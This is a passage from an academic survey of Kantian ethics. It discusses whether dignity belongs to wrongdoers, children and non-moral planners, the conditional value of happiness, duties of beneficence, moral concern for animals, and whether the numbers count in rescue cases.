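Dean answers in *Humanity as an Idea, as an Ideal, and as an End in Itself* (2013), where he now holds that "humanity" in the categorical imperative is an idea whose content is perfected human reason and virtue, not a trait that individuals have or lack. An idea, in Kant's technical sense, is a concept that reason produces without help from experience. When a person thinks of herself in this way, as a purely rational being, she places herself under obligation as the imperfect being she meets in experience. Dean finds the same contrast at 6:434–435, where Kant says that the human being as *homo noumenon*, a being of pure reason, has a dignity. Dean identifies this being with the idea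 of perfect virtue.

This answers Denis, but it weakens Dean's distinction between good people and bad ones. If humanity is perfect virtue, nobody we meet fully has it. An honest woman comes closer to it than a swindler, but Dean needs a further argument to show that coming closer makes her an end in herself.

Bader raises a different objection, about duties to oneself. Suppose a man degrades himself for money and loses his good will by doing so. If only a good will is an end in itself, he is no longer an end in himself, and it is hard to say what duty to himself he violated.

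### Hay and Kumar on dividing dignity

Bader's objection is close to the question that leads Hay (2012), in *Respect-Worthiness and Dignity*, to separate respect-worthiness and dignity, two things that other interpreters combine. She asks whether someone could degrade herself so far that nobody, herself included, had to respect her any longer. Her example is Tralala, a character in Hubert Selby's *Last Exit to Brooklyn* who robs drunken soldiers and laughs at a man her friends have beaten almost to death. At the end of the story, a group of men rape her. Hay thinks Tralala has lost something of great value through her own conduct, but that nothing she could have done would justify the rape.

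To explain both judgments, Hay proposes that people are *worthy of respect* because they have the capacity to set ends according to reason, but have *dignity* only insofar as they act morally. She compares this to Darwall's distinction between recognition respect, which we owe to everyone, and appraisal respect, which people earn by their conduct and can lose. Kant sometimes writes as if people could lose their dignity, as when he says that a liar "annihilates his dignity as a human being" (6:429). On Hay's reading, the liar keeps every protection he had before.

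Hay admits that many passages do not fit her proposal. At 6:462, Kant writes that "humanity itself is a dignity" and that to respect others is to recognize a dignity in them. At 6:435, he says that a person exacts respect from others by his dignity, which is the connection between dignity and respect that Hay denies. A few lines later, however, he calls humanity the object of that respect, as she would expect. If a wrongdoer has no dignity, as her proposal implies, then "admits of no equivalent" no longer describes him, and the ban on trading him for something else has to come from what Kant says about ends in themselves at 4:428.

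Kumar, by contrast, includes several features in dignity. He rejects Guyer's proposal that freedom is its single foundation. If Guyer means the freedom to choose anything, immoral choices would also have dignity, and if he means the freedom to follow the moral law, his view is hard to tell apart from the view that dignity rests on the capacity for morality. Kumar concludes that human dignity combines the dignity of the moral law with three kinds that belong to people: the dignity of being a person, of giving oneself the law, and of virtue. A vicious man has only the first of these three. Kumar takes 6:434–435 to distinguish two meanings of "person". The human being we can observe, who has both senses and reason, has only an ordinary value, while the rational and moral aspect of the same human being has dignity.

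Kumar applies this to a case of Kerstein's. A security officer at a large company is about to kill a journalist who has discovered financial irregularities there. Kerstein thinks that, on the standard view of dignity, the journalist would violate the officer's dignity by shooting first. Kumar says the journalist may shoot, because he would be choosing between a vicious, valueless action and the dignity of a person. Kumar adds that the officer's dignity as a person depends on *how* he dies, much as Kant allows the state to execute a criminal but not to have him quartered or torn apart by dogs (6:463).

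The verdict is plausible, but the officer's vice explains it poorly. If someone had drugged the officer so that he did not know what he was doing, the journalist could presumably still defend himself. And if a lack of virtue made killing easier to justify, the surgeon would have a better case for operating when her healthy patient is a murderer, even though he threatens nobody. The threat the officer poses better explains why the journalist may defend himself.

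### A murderer, a child and a planner

The positions lead to different verdicts on which of three beings are protected from being traded for something else: the unrepentant murderer, a small child, and a planner. The planner, which could be biological or artificial, compares its goals and reasons flawlessly about means. It knows moral rules as it knows the rules of chess, but it cannot follow a moral rule for the reason that the rule is right. The table shows each position's verdicts.

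| View | Murderer | Small child | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity to set ends | Protected | Protected once she can set ends, or from birth if a latent capacity counts | Protected |
| Capacity for morality | Protected | Protected if a capacity still to develop counts | Not protected |
| Dean | Protected indirectly | Protected indirectly | Indirectly at most |
| Hay | Protected, but without dignity | Same as for the capacity to set ends | Protected by her definition, but not by her reason for it |
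| Kumar | Protected, with part of full dignity | Arguably protected | Not protected |

A two-year-old who drags a chair to a shelf to reach the biscuits has set an end and found a means to it, but she cannot yet organize her ends into an idea of her own happiness or act from duty. A newborn can do none of these things. Wolemonwu (2019), in a review of Richard Dean's book, objects that Dean excludes babies and people with dementia, and suggests that their capacity to set ends is latent. This is reasonable for a newborn, who will normally develop the capacity. But Wolemonwu also applies the idea to people whose disabilities will always prevent them from setting ends. In their case, "latent capacity" seems to mean little more than membership of the species, which is not what Kant means by rational nature.

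Kant calls a newborn a person and says that parents may not destroy their child as if it were their property (6:280–281). This supports counting undeveloped rational capacities as a basis for dignity. It also fits Kumar's view, which bases the dignity of persons on a rational purpose that nature has built into human beings.

The planner is the clearest test of 6:434–435. If it can set ends but has no morally practical reason, then on Kant's account it has only a price, and the agent in the exchange case may take away its freedom for money. Bader accepts that we would owe such a being no respect, while Wood would deny that it could exist. Hay defines respect-worthiness so that the planner qualifies, but she also says that we must respect rational nature because it makes acting morally *possible*, which it does not do for the planner. She could answer by also requiring the capacity for morality,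 which would still protect Tralala.

The murderer has both capacities, so he is protected as fully as anyone else on either capacity reading. Dean has to justify protecting him in some other way. According to Frierson, Dean offers three reasons for treating people without a good will as if they had one.

One argument is that we can never be sure who has a good will, so we should presume that everyone does, as a court presumes a defendant innocent. Frierson objects that Kant thinks we can reliably tell that some people are evil. He adds that if only good people deserved respect, we ought to do our best to find out who they are.

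Dean's second reason is that a vicious person has everything he needs to acquire a good will, so we should not interfere with his acquiring one. This argument is more convincing for the child than for the murderer. Frierson replies that Kant denies we have a duty to make other people morally better (6:386), and that deceiving or coercing a bad man might improve him just as much as leaving him alone.

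The third reason comes from a procedure somewhat like Hill's. The moral rules are those that a union of people with good wills would agree on, and most of these people care about what happens to other sentient beings, whether or not those beings are good. The rules could therefore also protect animals, and the planner if it has feelings. But Frierson points out that this protection depends on what good people happen to care about.

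He also poses a dilemma. If reason requires us to treat every rational being as an end in itself, then every rational being is an end in itself, since Dean makes value depend on rational choice, and Dean's opponents are right. If reason does not require this, bad people have less protection than Dean suggests. Denis thinks Dean's arguments might secure rights for nearly everyone, but do not secure dignity for people who lack a good will.

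Dean can appeal to 6:463, where Kant says we cannot deny a vicious man all respect, "even though by his deeds he makes himself unworthy of it". The last words support Dean because they imply we can owe someone respect he does not deserve. But Kant also says this respect belongs to the man "in his quality as a human being", which is hard to explain unless the man still has the humanity that warrants it.

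In the killing case, Dean's first reason does not protect the murderer, since everyone knows what he is like. The second gives the surgeon a reason to spare him, but if the aim is to let people acquire or keep a good will, she can give five people that chance by killing one. Only the third can clearly forbid the operation. People with good wills would be very unlikely to let surgeons sort patients into the virtuous and the wicked, because surgeons make mistakes and patients would fear them. The murderer would then be safe, but mainly because the rule that protects him benefits everyone else.

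## Happiness as a good with conditions

Kant thinks a person's happiness is good only on a condition that the person may fail to meet. At the start of the *Groundwork*, he says that a rational and impartial spectator could take no satisfaction in the uninterrupted prosperity of someone who shows no trace of a good will (4:393). On this view, it would not be good for a murderer without a good will to be happy. This condition looks like an obstacle to maximizing welfare, since the usual reason for maximizing it is that happiness is good wherever it occurs.

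Kant uses "happiness" to mean a person's entire well-being and contentment with their condition. He counts it among the gifts of fortune and says it often makes people arrogant if they lack a good will. Everyone wants to be happy, but Kant doubts that anyone can say exactly what would make them happy (4:418).

### The highest good

In the *Critique of Practical Reason*, Kant distinguishes two senses of "highest good" (5:110–111). The *supreme* good is the condition of all other goods and has no further condition. The *complete* good is a whole that is not part of any greater whole of the same kind. Virtue, which Kant equates with being worthy of happiness, is the supreme good but not the complete one, because finite beings also need happiness. Kant argues that a perfectly rational and all-powerful being could not want someone to need and deserve happiness but go without it. The highest good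 for a person therefore consists of virtue and happiness together, and the highest good for a world is happiness in exact proportion to morality.

Kant thinks the ancient schools wrongly treated virtue and happiness as the same thing. The Stoics held that being aware of one's virtue is happiness, while the Epicureans held that virtue is being aware that one's principles lead to happiness. Kant replies that virtue and happiness often conflict. A witness who loses her job for telling the truth is no less virtuous, but she may be miserable, and Kant does not claim that she is really happy. He grants her only "self-contentment", a sense of needing nothing. Happiness is a separate good that she lacks, though it is not good "absolutely and in all respects", since its goodness depends on right conduct.

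### Good in itself, but only on a condition

Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that philosophers often confuse two contrasts. One is between what we value for its own sake and what we value as a means. The other is between what is good unconditionally and what is good only if something else holds. Happiness is an end, but its goodness is conditional. Confusing the contrasts also leads to mistakes about other goods. For example, people can listen to a song for its own sake even if it is good only because they enjoy it, but someone might infer that it is a mere means to pleasure.

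Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the main point but thinks Korsgaard needs more categories. For example, a man may value his wedding ring because of his marriage, rather than for its own sake or for its effects. Langton also distinguishes conditional value from extrinsic value, which depends on something outside the thing itself. Bader likewise holds that happiness has *conditional intrinsic value*. This is roughly like a match, which burns because of what it is made of, but only where there is oxygen.

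Langton lists three ways in which the goodness of happiness could depend on a good will:

- Happiness might be *useful* to a good will, by making duty easier.
- A person with a good will might *deserve* it.
- It might be good because a person with a good will has *chosen* it.

Korsgaard emphasizes choice, as in her regress argument. Langton argues that Kant's main reason for treating happiness as a conditional good is desert. The texts support her, since the remark about the spectator and the account of the highest good both concern worthiness to be happy.

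Langton illustrates the difference with Maria von Herbert, a reader of Kant's who wrote to him in 1791 after a love affair ended. In a later letter, she told him that nothing attracted her any more and that she found the demands of morality too easy. It would surely be good for Maria to be happy. Her happiness would be good whether or not she wanted it if the condition is desert, but if the condition is choice, it seems to have no value for her while she does not value it.

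Korsgaard later concluded that we confer value even on ourselves, which Langton thinks abandons the unconditional worth central to Kant's philosophy. Erkan (2025) defends a modified version of Korsgaard's position in *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value in Light of Sangiovanni, Guyer, and Langton*. However that dispute is resolved, desert is the better account of what Kant says about happiness.

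### The duty to make others happy

Kant holds that everyone has a duty to adopt the happiness of others as an end. We have no such duty towards our own happiness, because we want it anyway and duty involves constraint (6:386–388). Other people may decide what belongs to their happiness, but we may decline to provide things we do not consider part of it, unless they have a right to them (6:388). We also have no duty to further immoral ends. A helper may not force a gift on an adult, even if she thinks she knows better what would make him happy (6:454).

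The duty of beneficence does not seem to depend on desert. Kant says that we owe it even to people who hate humanity (6:402), though the spectator would hardly enjoy seeing them prosper. These claims are compatible if the spectator judges how well a person's whole life fits his character, while a helper responds to his need without judging his character. But then the duty to help someone cannot rest simply on his happiness being good.

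Kant argues that we have a duty of beneficence because each of us wants help when in need, so we cannot will that everyone refuse to give it (4:423, 6:453). Formosa and Sticker, in *Kant and the Demandingness of the Virtue of Beneficence*, point out that this argument establishes little. A man who resolved to help somebody just once in his life would pass the test, because a world of such people would still offer some hope of help. The formula of humanity requires more, since it demands that we further others' ends (4:430).

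Kant calls the duty to promote others' happiness wide and says that "no specific limits can be assigned" to what we should do (6:393). But he also says that latitude only permits us to limit one maxim of duty by another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbor (6:390). Formosa and Sticker attribute to Jens Timmermann the rigorist reading that we may therefore never pursue our own pleasure when we could be fulfilling a duty. Thomas Hill's more lenient reading sometimes allows us to pursue our own pleasure instead.

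Formosa and Sticker take a middle position, based on Kant's remark that a law of benevolence for everyone must include the agent (6:451). On their view, our own permissible ends are among those that morality protects, so we need no exception to pursue them. We may even give them priority, because Kant says that each of us is closer to himself than to anyone else. Helping more is more virtuous, up to the point where we would need help ourselves, but only indifference counts as a vice. This explains well why a person may go to a concert, but avoiding indifference is a low standard when someone is drowning nearby.

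In *Duties and Choices in Philanthropic Giving*, Hill deals with emergencies by recognizing two duties. The general duty to promote happiness does not specify whose happiness to promote, how, or how much, while a stricter duty requires us to help people in distress when we easily can. He discusses David Cummiskey's complaint that such a principle of beneficence is too "anemic", but the stricter duty weakens that complaint.

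### The case against maximizing welfare

These ideas yield an argument that we have no duty to produce as much welfare as possible:

1. The happiness we have a duty to promote consists in particular people achieving their permissible ends.
2. The duty to promote it is imperfect, so it leaves latitude.
3. Nobody's happiness is a quantity that we owe to the world. We promote it for the sake of the person whose happiness it is.
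4. So we have no duty to maximize the total.

The first premise does not exclude maximizing, because a utilitarian could define welfare as the achievement of permissible ends and tell us to bring about as much of it as possible. The second premise excludes maximizing only if latitude allows us to do less good than we could. That claim comes close to assuming the conclusion, and a rigorist would deny it anyway.

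The argument depends most on its third premise. If we had a duty to produce a quantity of happiness in the world, we would leave part of that duty unfulfilled whenever we did less than we could, and latitude would be hard to explain. But a woman who visits one sick friend and not another may care about both, and neither friend has to see her choice as a failure to care.

Kant's wording at 4:430 supports this premise, since he says that the ends of a *subject* who is an end in itself must also be my ends. A person's ends matter because they are hers. But he adds "as much as possible", which sounds like maximizing. Formosa and Sticker reply that Kant says this is required for the idea of humanity to have its *full* effect on us, which suggests an ideal we can approach by degrees. The reply is plausible, but it relies on the *Metaphysics of Morals* to interpret the earlier *Groundwork*.

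### Ten units or a hundred

Suppose Ruth has one free Saturday. She could help Clara frame photographs, which would give Clara 10 units of well-being, or help Daniel finish a boat he has been building for years, which would give him 100. Clara and Daniel are strangers to her, and neither is in distress.

Nothing in Kant forbids Ruth from choosing to help Daniel rather than Clara because he would gain more. Formosa and Sticker note that the ends people set for themselves have a price, unlike the people who set them. Ruth can therefore compare a finished boat with framed photographs without violating the ban on comparing dignity with price (4:435). She does not rank Daniel above Clara or use anyone by making this comparison.

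Nothing in Kant clearly requires Ruth to help Daniel, either. The general duty leaves open whose happiness she should promote, so she fulfills it whichever of the two she helps. Even the rigorist reading, which might forbid her to spend the day at the beach, does not settle which of them she should help. Kant connects degrees of virtue with the strength of a person's resolution (6:390), and he says that a benefactor's virtue is greater when her means are limited (6:453). Ruth gives up one Saturday in either case, so even if helping Daniel does more good, that does not seem to make it more virtuous.

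It would still be odd if the size of the gain didn't matter at all. If Ruth has made both people's ends her own, the boat's importance to Daniel is a good reason to help him. On Kant's view she may act on that reason, but she does no wrong if she helps Clara instead because Ruth herself likes photographs.

Two variations show where the third premise matters. In the first, both benefits would go to Clara, who wants the larger one. Ruth could then hardly claim to be acting for Clara's sake while providing the smaller. In the second, Clara has fallen and cannot get up, and helping her would spare her 10 units of pain. Hill's stricter duty requires Ruth to help Clara first, even if Daniel would gain 100 units from her help, or 10,000, whereas simply maximizing welfare would require her to leave Clara on the floor.

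### Adding up happiness that meets the condition

The obvious objection is that goods with conditions can still be added together. A shop may accept only valid coupons, but ten valid coupons are still worth more than one. If Clara and Daniel both have good wills, then each person's happiness is good, and 100 units of happiness seem better than 10. Cummiskey ranks happiness below life and liberty but still tells us to promote it, and he can do this while accepting everything Kant says about the condition on its goodness.

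Kant's own ideal makes the objection stronger. If one person is twice as virtuous as another, happiness of 10 and 20 units would match their virtue, but so would 100 and 200. An impartial spectator would surely prefer the second world. In *Happiness Proportioned to Virtue*, O'Connell (2012) defends the view that the highest good is happiness in proportion to virtue, and concludes that it implies maximizing both.

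Bader's account suggests one reply, since he holds that the highest good of the world is an object only for God's will. This reply is incomplete because, as Bader acknowledges, morality makes the happiness of others an end for all of us.

In *Kant on 'Good', the Good, and the Duty to Promote the Highest Good*, Kleingeld notes that a duty to bring about happiness in proportion to virtue seems to require us to act as moral judges, which Kant considers impossible for us. This counts against distributing benefits by merit, but someone could presume that everyone is equally deserving and maximize total happiness on that basis.

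A better reply uses a distinction that O'Connell also draws, between the highest good as a standard for evaluating the world and as something for us to bring about. Ruth can agree that Daniel's larger gain would make the world better and still deny that she has a duty to bring about the best result. She needs the third premise for this reply, because the conditional value of happiness does not explain why she may choose the smaller good.

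Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, offers the basis for a more radical answer. She distinguishes things that are "just-plain-good" from things that are good *for someone*, and argues that goodness for someone comes first. If so, we can ask for whom a total of 110 units would be good. Clara would have 10 of them and Daniel 100, but nobody would have 110. Korsgaard can say that a world in which both gain is better because it is better for each of them, but not that Daniel's gain makes up for Clara's loss merely because it is larger. This makes it harder for her to explain why, as most people think, one person's agony is worse than another's mild headache, even though nobody suffers both. She could compare what each person stands to lose without adding anything up, but she would then need a principle for making such comparisons.

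### Creatures that suffer but cannot reason

A dog cannot have a good will or a bad one, so it cannot deserve its contentment or be unworthy of it. Kant's remarks about the spectator therefore leave open whether a dog's contentment is good. He is clearer about duty, arguing that we have duties *regarding* animals but duties *to* human beings only (6:442–443). He thinks cruelty to animals is wrong because it dulls our sympathy with their suffering, which helps us treat other people well. He also condemns painful experiments done merely for speculation, and thinks we should be grateful for the long service of an old horse or dog, though he counts this gratitude as a duty to ourselves.

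Suppose the last human being alive torments a dog on the day before he dies. Kant can still say that the man violates a duty to himself, but not that he wrongs the dog. This seems to misidentify what is wrong with the act, since the obvious objection is that it hurts the dog.

Korsgaard revises Kant on this point in *Fellow Creatures* (2018). She distinguishes two senses of "end in itself" that Kant did not separate. In one sense, an end in itself is a being that can make moral laws for itself and others, which only rational beings can do. In the other, it is a being whose good matters for its own sake. Her argument that animals are ends in themselves in this second sense goes roughly as follows:

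1. When we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as something that matters and that others also have reason to respect.
2. Much of it, such as food, rest and freedom from pain, is good for us because we are animals, not because we are rational.
3. We have no insight into a separate realm of values that would tell us these things matter. We only know that they are good for us.
4. So we are in effect claiming that what is good for a creature with a good of its own matters, and other animals are such creatures.

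Korsgaard holds that an animal has a good of its own because it is conscious of how it is doing, for instance when it feels hunger or pain. In the 2025 selections she mentions that cleaning the filter is good for an air conditioner, but only by analogy with what is good for someone.

A more orthodox Kantian can resist the last step of Korsgaard's argument. A citizen may claim medical treatment because she is ill, but she can claim it from the state only because she is a citizen. Similarly, a person's toothache may matter both because it hurts and because she is a rational being. Korsgaard can answer that reason enables the person to make the claim, but the claim is about her pain, which she could have without reason. This reply makes Korsgaard's conclusion attractive, but it does not show that everyone who values their own comfort must accept it.

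In *The Unity of the Moral Domain*, Fix stays closer to Kant. He bases both our obligations and our claims to moral treatment on practical reason, and defends this account against the objection that it leaves out infants, infirm people and other animals.

Korsgaard's revision brings animals into morality without reviving the duty to maximize. She holds that things are always important *to* someone, so she rejects the idea that human beings are simply more important than other animals. But her revision challenges the claim that everything has either a price or a dignity (4:434). For Kant, a sheepdog has only a price. If Korsgaard is right, it matters for its own sake even though it lacks what Kant gives as the ground of dignity, a share in making moral laws.

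## Saving one person or several

Korsgaard asks for whom a larger total of happiness would be good, and the same question applies to lives. Taurek (1977) used it in *Should the Numbers Count?* to deny that we must save the larger of two groups. In his main example, he has a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them needs all of it, while the other five need only a fifth each. Taurek thinks he may give it all to the one. Spiegel (2025) quotes this example in *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity*.

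The rescue case has the same structure, since the rescuer can reach either one injured person or five. If a person has no equivalent, it is hard to see how five people could be worth more than one. But most people believe the rescuer should drive to the five, so a Kantian has to justify that belief or show that it is mistaken.

### Taurek on objects and people

Walden (2020), in *Incomparable Numbers*, quotes a passage in which Taurek contrasts people with objects. If Taurek could save either one object from a fire or five others, each equally valuable, he would save the five, because together they are "five times more valuable in my eyes than the one". He cannot think of people this way. He empathizes with them, and he cares what happens to each mainly because that person is terribly concerned about it. A collector who loses five vases loses more than a collector who loses one, but when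 five people die, nobody loses more than one life.

Taurek therefore won't call the five deaths worse than the one unless he can explain "to whom or for whom" they would be worse (quoted in Muñoz 2022, *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*). The contrast resembles Kant's distinction between price and dignity, but Taurek bases it on empathy rather than rational nature.

Taurek also argues from friendship. If the person who needs the whole dose is the rescuer's friend, most people agree that the rescuer may save him. In Taurek's view, the rescuer would be acting because he cares more about his friend than about the five, not because he has a special obligation. Merely liking someone would hardly release the rescuer from a duty to save the five, so Taurek concludes that he has no such duty, even when all six are strangers. However, the duty might include an exception for people the rescuer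 cares about, as many duties to help do.

According to Taurek, the friend could also keep the drug for himself if he owned it, and we may do for him whatever he may do for himself. *Innumerate Ethics* (Parfit 1978) examines a similar argument about a choice between one stranger's life and another's arm. If the second stranger may save his own arm, and we ought to do whatever he ought to do, then we have no duty to save the first stranger's life. Parfit asks whether some difference between us and the second stranger could explain why only we have this duty, and an obvious one is that the arm is his.

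Taurek's position is less permissive than it sounds. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) explains that Taurek does not let the rescuer stay at home if helping requires little sacrifice, or save only one of the five and waste the rest of the drug. Muñoz also corrects the common belief that Taurek requires a coin toss. Taurek says only that he *would* toss a coin if his sole motive were equal concern for everyone.

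Walden finds the appeal to empathy inadequate. A rescuer who felt such concern would be wholly absorbed by one person's need, then by the next person's, and would have no standpoint from which to reconcile their needs. We usually correct our empathy by taking a more impartial view, and from that view it may seem appropriate to add people up.

### Walden's case against comparing persons

The simplest argument for saving the five is that all six people have equal worth, so five of them together have more worth than one, and we therefore ought to save the five. Most critics object to adding people's worth together, but Walden objects to the claim of equal worth, because he thinks moral reasoning cannot rely on comparing persons at all.

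He finds no adequate argument for this in Kant. At 4:436 Kant seems to reason that because the law determines all worth and persons give the law, persons have incomparable worth. The conclusion does not follow. Judges determine the scores in a skating competition, for example, but we can still compare one judge with another.

The philosopher David Velleman holds that a person's value calls for a response to that person alone. In words that Walden quotes in his later paper on infinite value, it "calls for appreciating him by setting him apart". Comparing him with someone else would be the wrong response to his value. Walden agrees, but notes that Velleman supports the claim mainly by showing that it would solve certain problems about love, which is only circumstantial evidence for a claim about everyone's value.

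Walden offers his own argument, which goes roughly as follows:

1. Comparing the value of two things commits us to exchanging them on some terms. If a burglar says that myrrh is ten times more valuable than frankincense but steals only frankincense, something has gone wrong with his judgment or his sincerity.
2. Considering an exchange means supposing that we might end up without the thing we give up.
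3. Some shared activities consist of particular people. If two friends go sailing, their trip would not be the same trip if a nephew replaced one of them. Walden calls such activities *rigid*.
4. People deliberating within a rigid activity take its members' participation for granted. They cannot also suppose that they might be without one of those members.
5. Moral reasoning is a rigid activity, and every member of the moral community takes part in it.
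6. So moral reasoning cannot rely on comparing a person's value with the value of anything else.

The fifth step rests on the idea that having a moral duty means being accountable to other people. Suppose a woman wants to borrow Greg's car without permission to take her aunt to the emergency room. She has to consider what Greg himself could hold against her, not what someone else in his place could. Greg can't veto her decision, but she is reasoning with him, even if he never learns of it.

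Rescue cases raise a problem for the fourth step. Walden considers a crew wondering what to do if a sick shipmate dies, and replies that they are deliberating about a different trip, which only the survivors would make. But a rescuer choosing between saving one person and saving five has to consider futures in which some of them are dead. If considering those futures means she is no longer reasoning morally, she cannot reason morally about the rescue at all. If she can consider those deaths and still treat all six as people she must answer to, it is unclear why comparing their worth should exclude anyone from the activity.

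The conclusion also applies to comparisons between persons and things. On Walden's view, we cannot even rely in moral reasoning on the claim that a person is more valuable than a rock. This fits badly with 4:435, where Kant puts dignity infinitely above price. In the exchange case, the agent would need some other reason to refuse the money.

Even if the argument succeeds, it rules out only certain justifications, not any particular choice. The rescuer may not justify saving the five on the grounds that they are worth more, or tossing a coin on the grounds that all six are worth the same. Someone could appeal instead to a formal requirement to treat people alike. Walden replies that too many procedures would satisfy this requirement, including spinning a wheel to pick who will *not* be rescued. He leaves open whether morality recommends any choice at all.

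### Tenenbaum's way of saving the many

Tenenbaum accepts that persons have no equivalent and still argues for a duty to save the larger group when all are strangers. In his example, a man in a rowboat can save either Larry and Mary in one stream or Jeri in another. Tenenbaum begins with two principles:

- *No Defeat*: the supposedly greater value of saving two lives does not defeat the reason to save one.
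- *Pareto*: if someone can save two people instead of only one of them, at almost no extra cost, he should save both.

He bases No Defeat on Kant's idea of dignity. If something has a price, we can trade up. A bystander reluctant to ruin his expensive shoes by wading into a pond has no reason to refuse if someone offers him an identical pair and extra money. But a rescuer who abandons one child to save two others has not traded up, because the lost child had no price that the other two could exceed. The Pareto principle just applies the duty of easy rescue to someone who is already saving one person, and involves no such trade.

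Together, the principles seem to support Taurek. The rower is not permitted to save Larry and leave Mary, because he could save both. But the reason to save Larry and Mary does not defeat the reason to save Jeri, so it seems he is permitted to go to either stream.

Tenenbaum adapts an example from Caspar Hare to show why this is too quick. A woman's house is on fire, and the firefighters can save either her Fabergé egg or her wedding album. She values them so differently that neither seems better, but they do not seem equally good. Finding a 100-dollar bill with the album would not settle the choice. Suppose instead that the egg and the album are in identical boxes, she has forgotten which is in which, and a 100-dollar bill lies beside box B. She should ask the firefighters to save box B, even though she would be free to choose box A if she knew what was in it.

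Tenenbaum explains the difference by the reasons she can act on. If she knew that the egg was in box A, its beauty would be a sufficient reason to choose that box. But she can say only that box A might contain the egg. Box B might contain it too, and it also comes with 100 dollars.

The rower's position is similar. He knows nothing relevant about the three strangers, so his reason to go to Jeri is that he can save *a person* there. He has the same reason to save Larry, and in Larry's stream he can save Mary too. The Pareto principle now applies, so he should go to Larry and Mary, and he can conclude this without judging that two people have more worth than one.

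One might object that Jeri's dignity is a good enough reason to save her, whoever she is. Tenenbaum agrees that it is a good reason, but the rower has the same reason to save Larry. Dignity belongs to particular people, who are not just containers for it, and the rower does not yet have access to the reason to save this particular person.

A rescuer who has begun to save someone does have access to that reason. In another of Tenenbaum's examples, a lifeguard phones Sam to say that a baby, Chris, is drowning in a nearby pond. Sam finds him, waves, and wades in when he smiles back. The lifeguard calls again to say that two babies are drowning in another pond and that Sam should leave Chris. Tenenbaum thinks Sam may carry on, because she is now saving *Chris* and not just some baby. If the second call had come before she saw him, carrying on would have been hard to justify.

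A critic might call this a sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something only because of the effort already spent on it. Tenenbaum replies that if we were making this mistake, we would be just as willing to excuse Sam when she was halfway to the pond but had not yet seen Chris, and he thinks we are not.

This is the best account of how a Kantian can deny that worth adds up and still tell the rescuer to save the five. But it relies heavily on acquaintance. Tenenbaum says that a distant glimpse of someone is not enough and that the rescuer's practical thinking must engage with the person more robustly, but he admits that he has not explained exactly what this requires. The view is also awkward when the rescuer knows everyone at risk. Suppose a fire breaks out on a ward where a nurse has cared for all six patients for a month. She has a reason to save each of them in particular,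 so the Pareto principle no longer applies and she may apparently save one and leave five, whereas a stranger would have to save the five.

Tenenbaum leaves open how to treat cases with very large numbers. Many people would deny that Sam may save Chris if Sam could save millions of other babies instead. He thinks a Kantian who agrees with them must show either that such a difference in numbers at some point becomes a difference in quality, or that it changes which actions are available.

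### Lotteries and tie-breaking

Jens Timmermann proposes a lottery that counts each person without adding people up. In the version Walden describes, everyone in danger gets an equal sector on a wheel of fortune. If the wheel picks any member of a group, the rescuer goes to that person and saves the companions too. The table compares the procedures in the rescue case.

| Procedure | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved |
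|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 |
| Timmermann's lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4⅓ |
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The lottery gives each person a share in the decision. The five benefit from being together only because the rescuer can save them all on one trip. But on one spin of the wheel in six, she drives past five people she could have saved.

Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that the rescuer should go straight to the five. If one person were in danger at each scene, their claims would balance, and she could go either way. If a second person were in danger at one of the scenes and she could still go either way, she would be deciding as if that person were not there. The second person could complain that his life made no difference, so, on this argument, his claim must break the tie.

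Otsuka, in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, rejects this tie-breaking argument, citing his 2000 paper criticizing it. Muñoz quotes that paper's claim that a defender of Taurek can also give "equal and positive weight" to each person's life. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, raises a related objection, that an additional person can make a difference by improving a group's chances without settling which group to save. Timmermann's lottery supports this objection. The tie-breaking argument also seems to add claims together, because the additional person's claim outweighs nothing alone and tips the balance only when combined with his companion's.

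Muñoz explains the dispute by comparing rescue principles to voting rules. Majority rule treats voters equally because it does not matter who casts which vote. Unanimity rule also treats them equally, since everyone has the same veto, but only under majority rule can one changed vote break a tie. Kamm and Scanlon assume that equality requires this tie-breaking feature, while Muñoz thinks it requires only that it not matter who casts which vote. If he is right, the equal dignity of persons is compatible with both Taurek's view and his opponents'.

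Another of Kamm's arguments conflicts with Kant's phrase. Suppose we can save Al, or Bob, or both Bob and Cait. Saving Bob and Cait is better than saving only Bob, and saving Bob is just as good as saving Al. Kamm concludes that saving Bob and Cait must be better than saving Al. This last step treats Al and Bob as equivalents that we may swap in any comparison. Muñoz replies for Taurek that their lives may instead be *on a par*, meaning that neither is better and the two are comparable, but they are good in different ways and not interchangeable. Anyone who holds that one person cannot be another's equivalent can give the same reply.

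### Counting losses without adding up worth

Otsuka argues that refusing to add people's claims together can lead to irrational choices. A disease has paralyzed all the limbs of four people, and a doctor has three pills. For three of the patients, one pill restores both arms and further pills do nothing. For the fourth patient, each pill restores one limb. The doctor can divide the pills in four ways.

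| Division | Each treated member of the group of three | Fourth patient |
|---|---|---|
| A: three pills to the group | Three people regain two limbs each | Regains none |
| B: two to the group, one to the fourth | Two people regain two limbs each | Regains one limb |
| C: one to the group, two to the fourth | One person regains two limbs | Regains two limbs |
| D: all three to the fourth | Nobody regains any | Regains three limbs |

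Division A is better than B because the third pill restores two limbs to one person instead of one limb to someone else. For the same reason, B is better than C, and C is better than D. But D restores three limbs to one person, while A restores at most two to any one person. A doctor who will not add claims together must therefore prefer D to A. Her preferences then form a circle, so whichever division she chooses, she ought to have chosen another.

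*Don't Count on Taurek* answers Kirsten Meyer's challenge to Otsuka's argument, but rejects the argument for other reasons and develops a similar one against Taurek. Neither argument requires us to add up the worth of persons. A Kantian can avoid the circle by accepting that three people's lost limbs count for more than one person's, while denying that three people are worth more than one.

Zhang uses losses in this way, but only as the background to complaints that individuals can make for themselves. Suppose a rescuer can save either Ann or both Ben and Cleo, and she saves Ann. She has treated Ann's life as important enough to justify letting two people die. Ben's life is equally important, and saving him would have meant letting only one person die, because Cleo would have survived with him. So if the rescuer had enough reason to save Ann, she had an even stronger reason to save Ben. Ben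 can complain that she undervalued his life, and so can Cleo. Ben's complaint would have been stronger still if he had been one of a million people she could have saved together.

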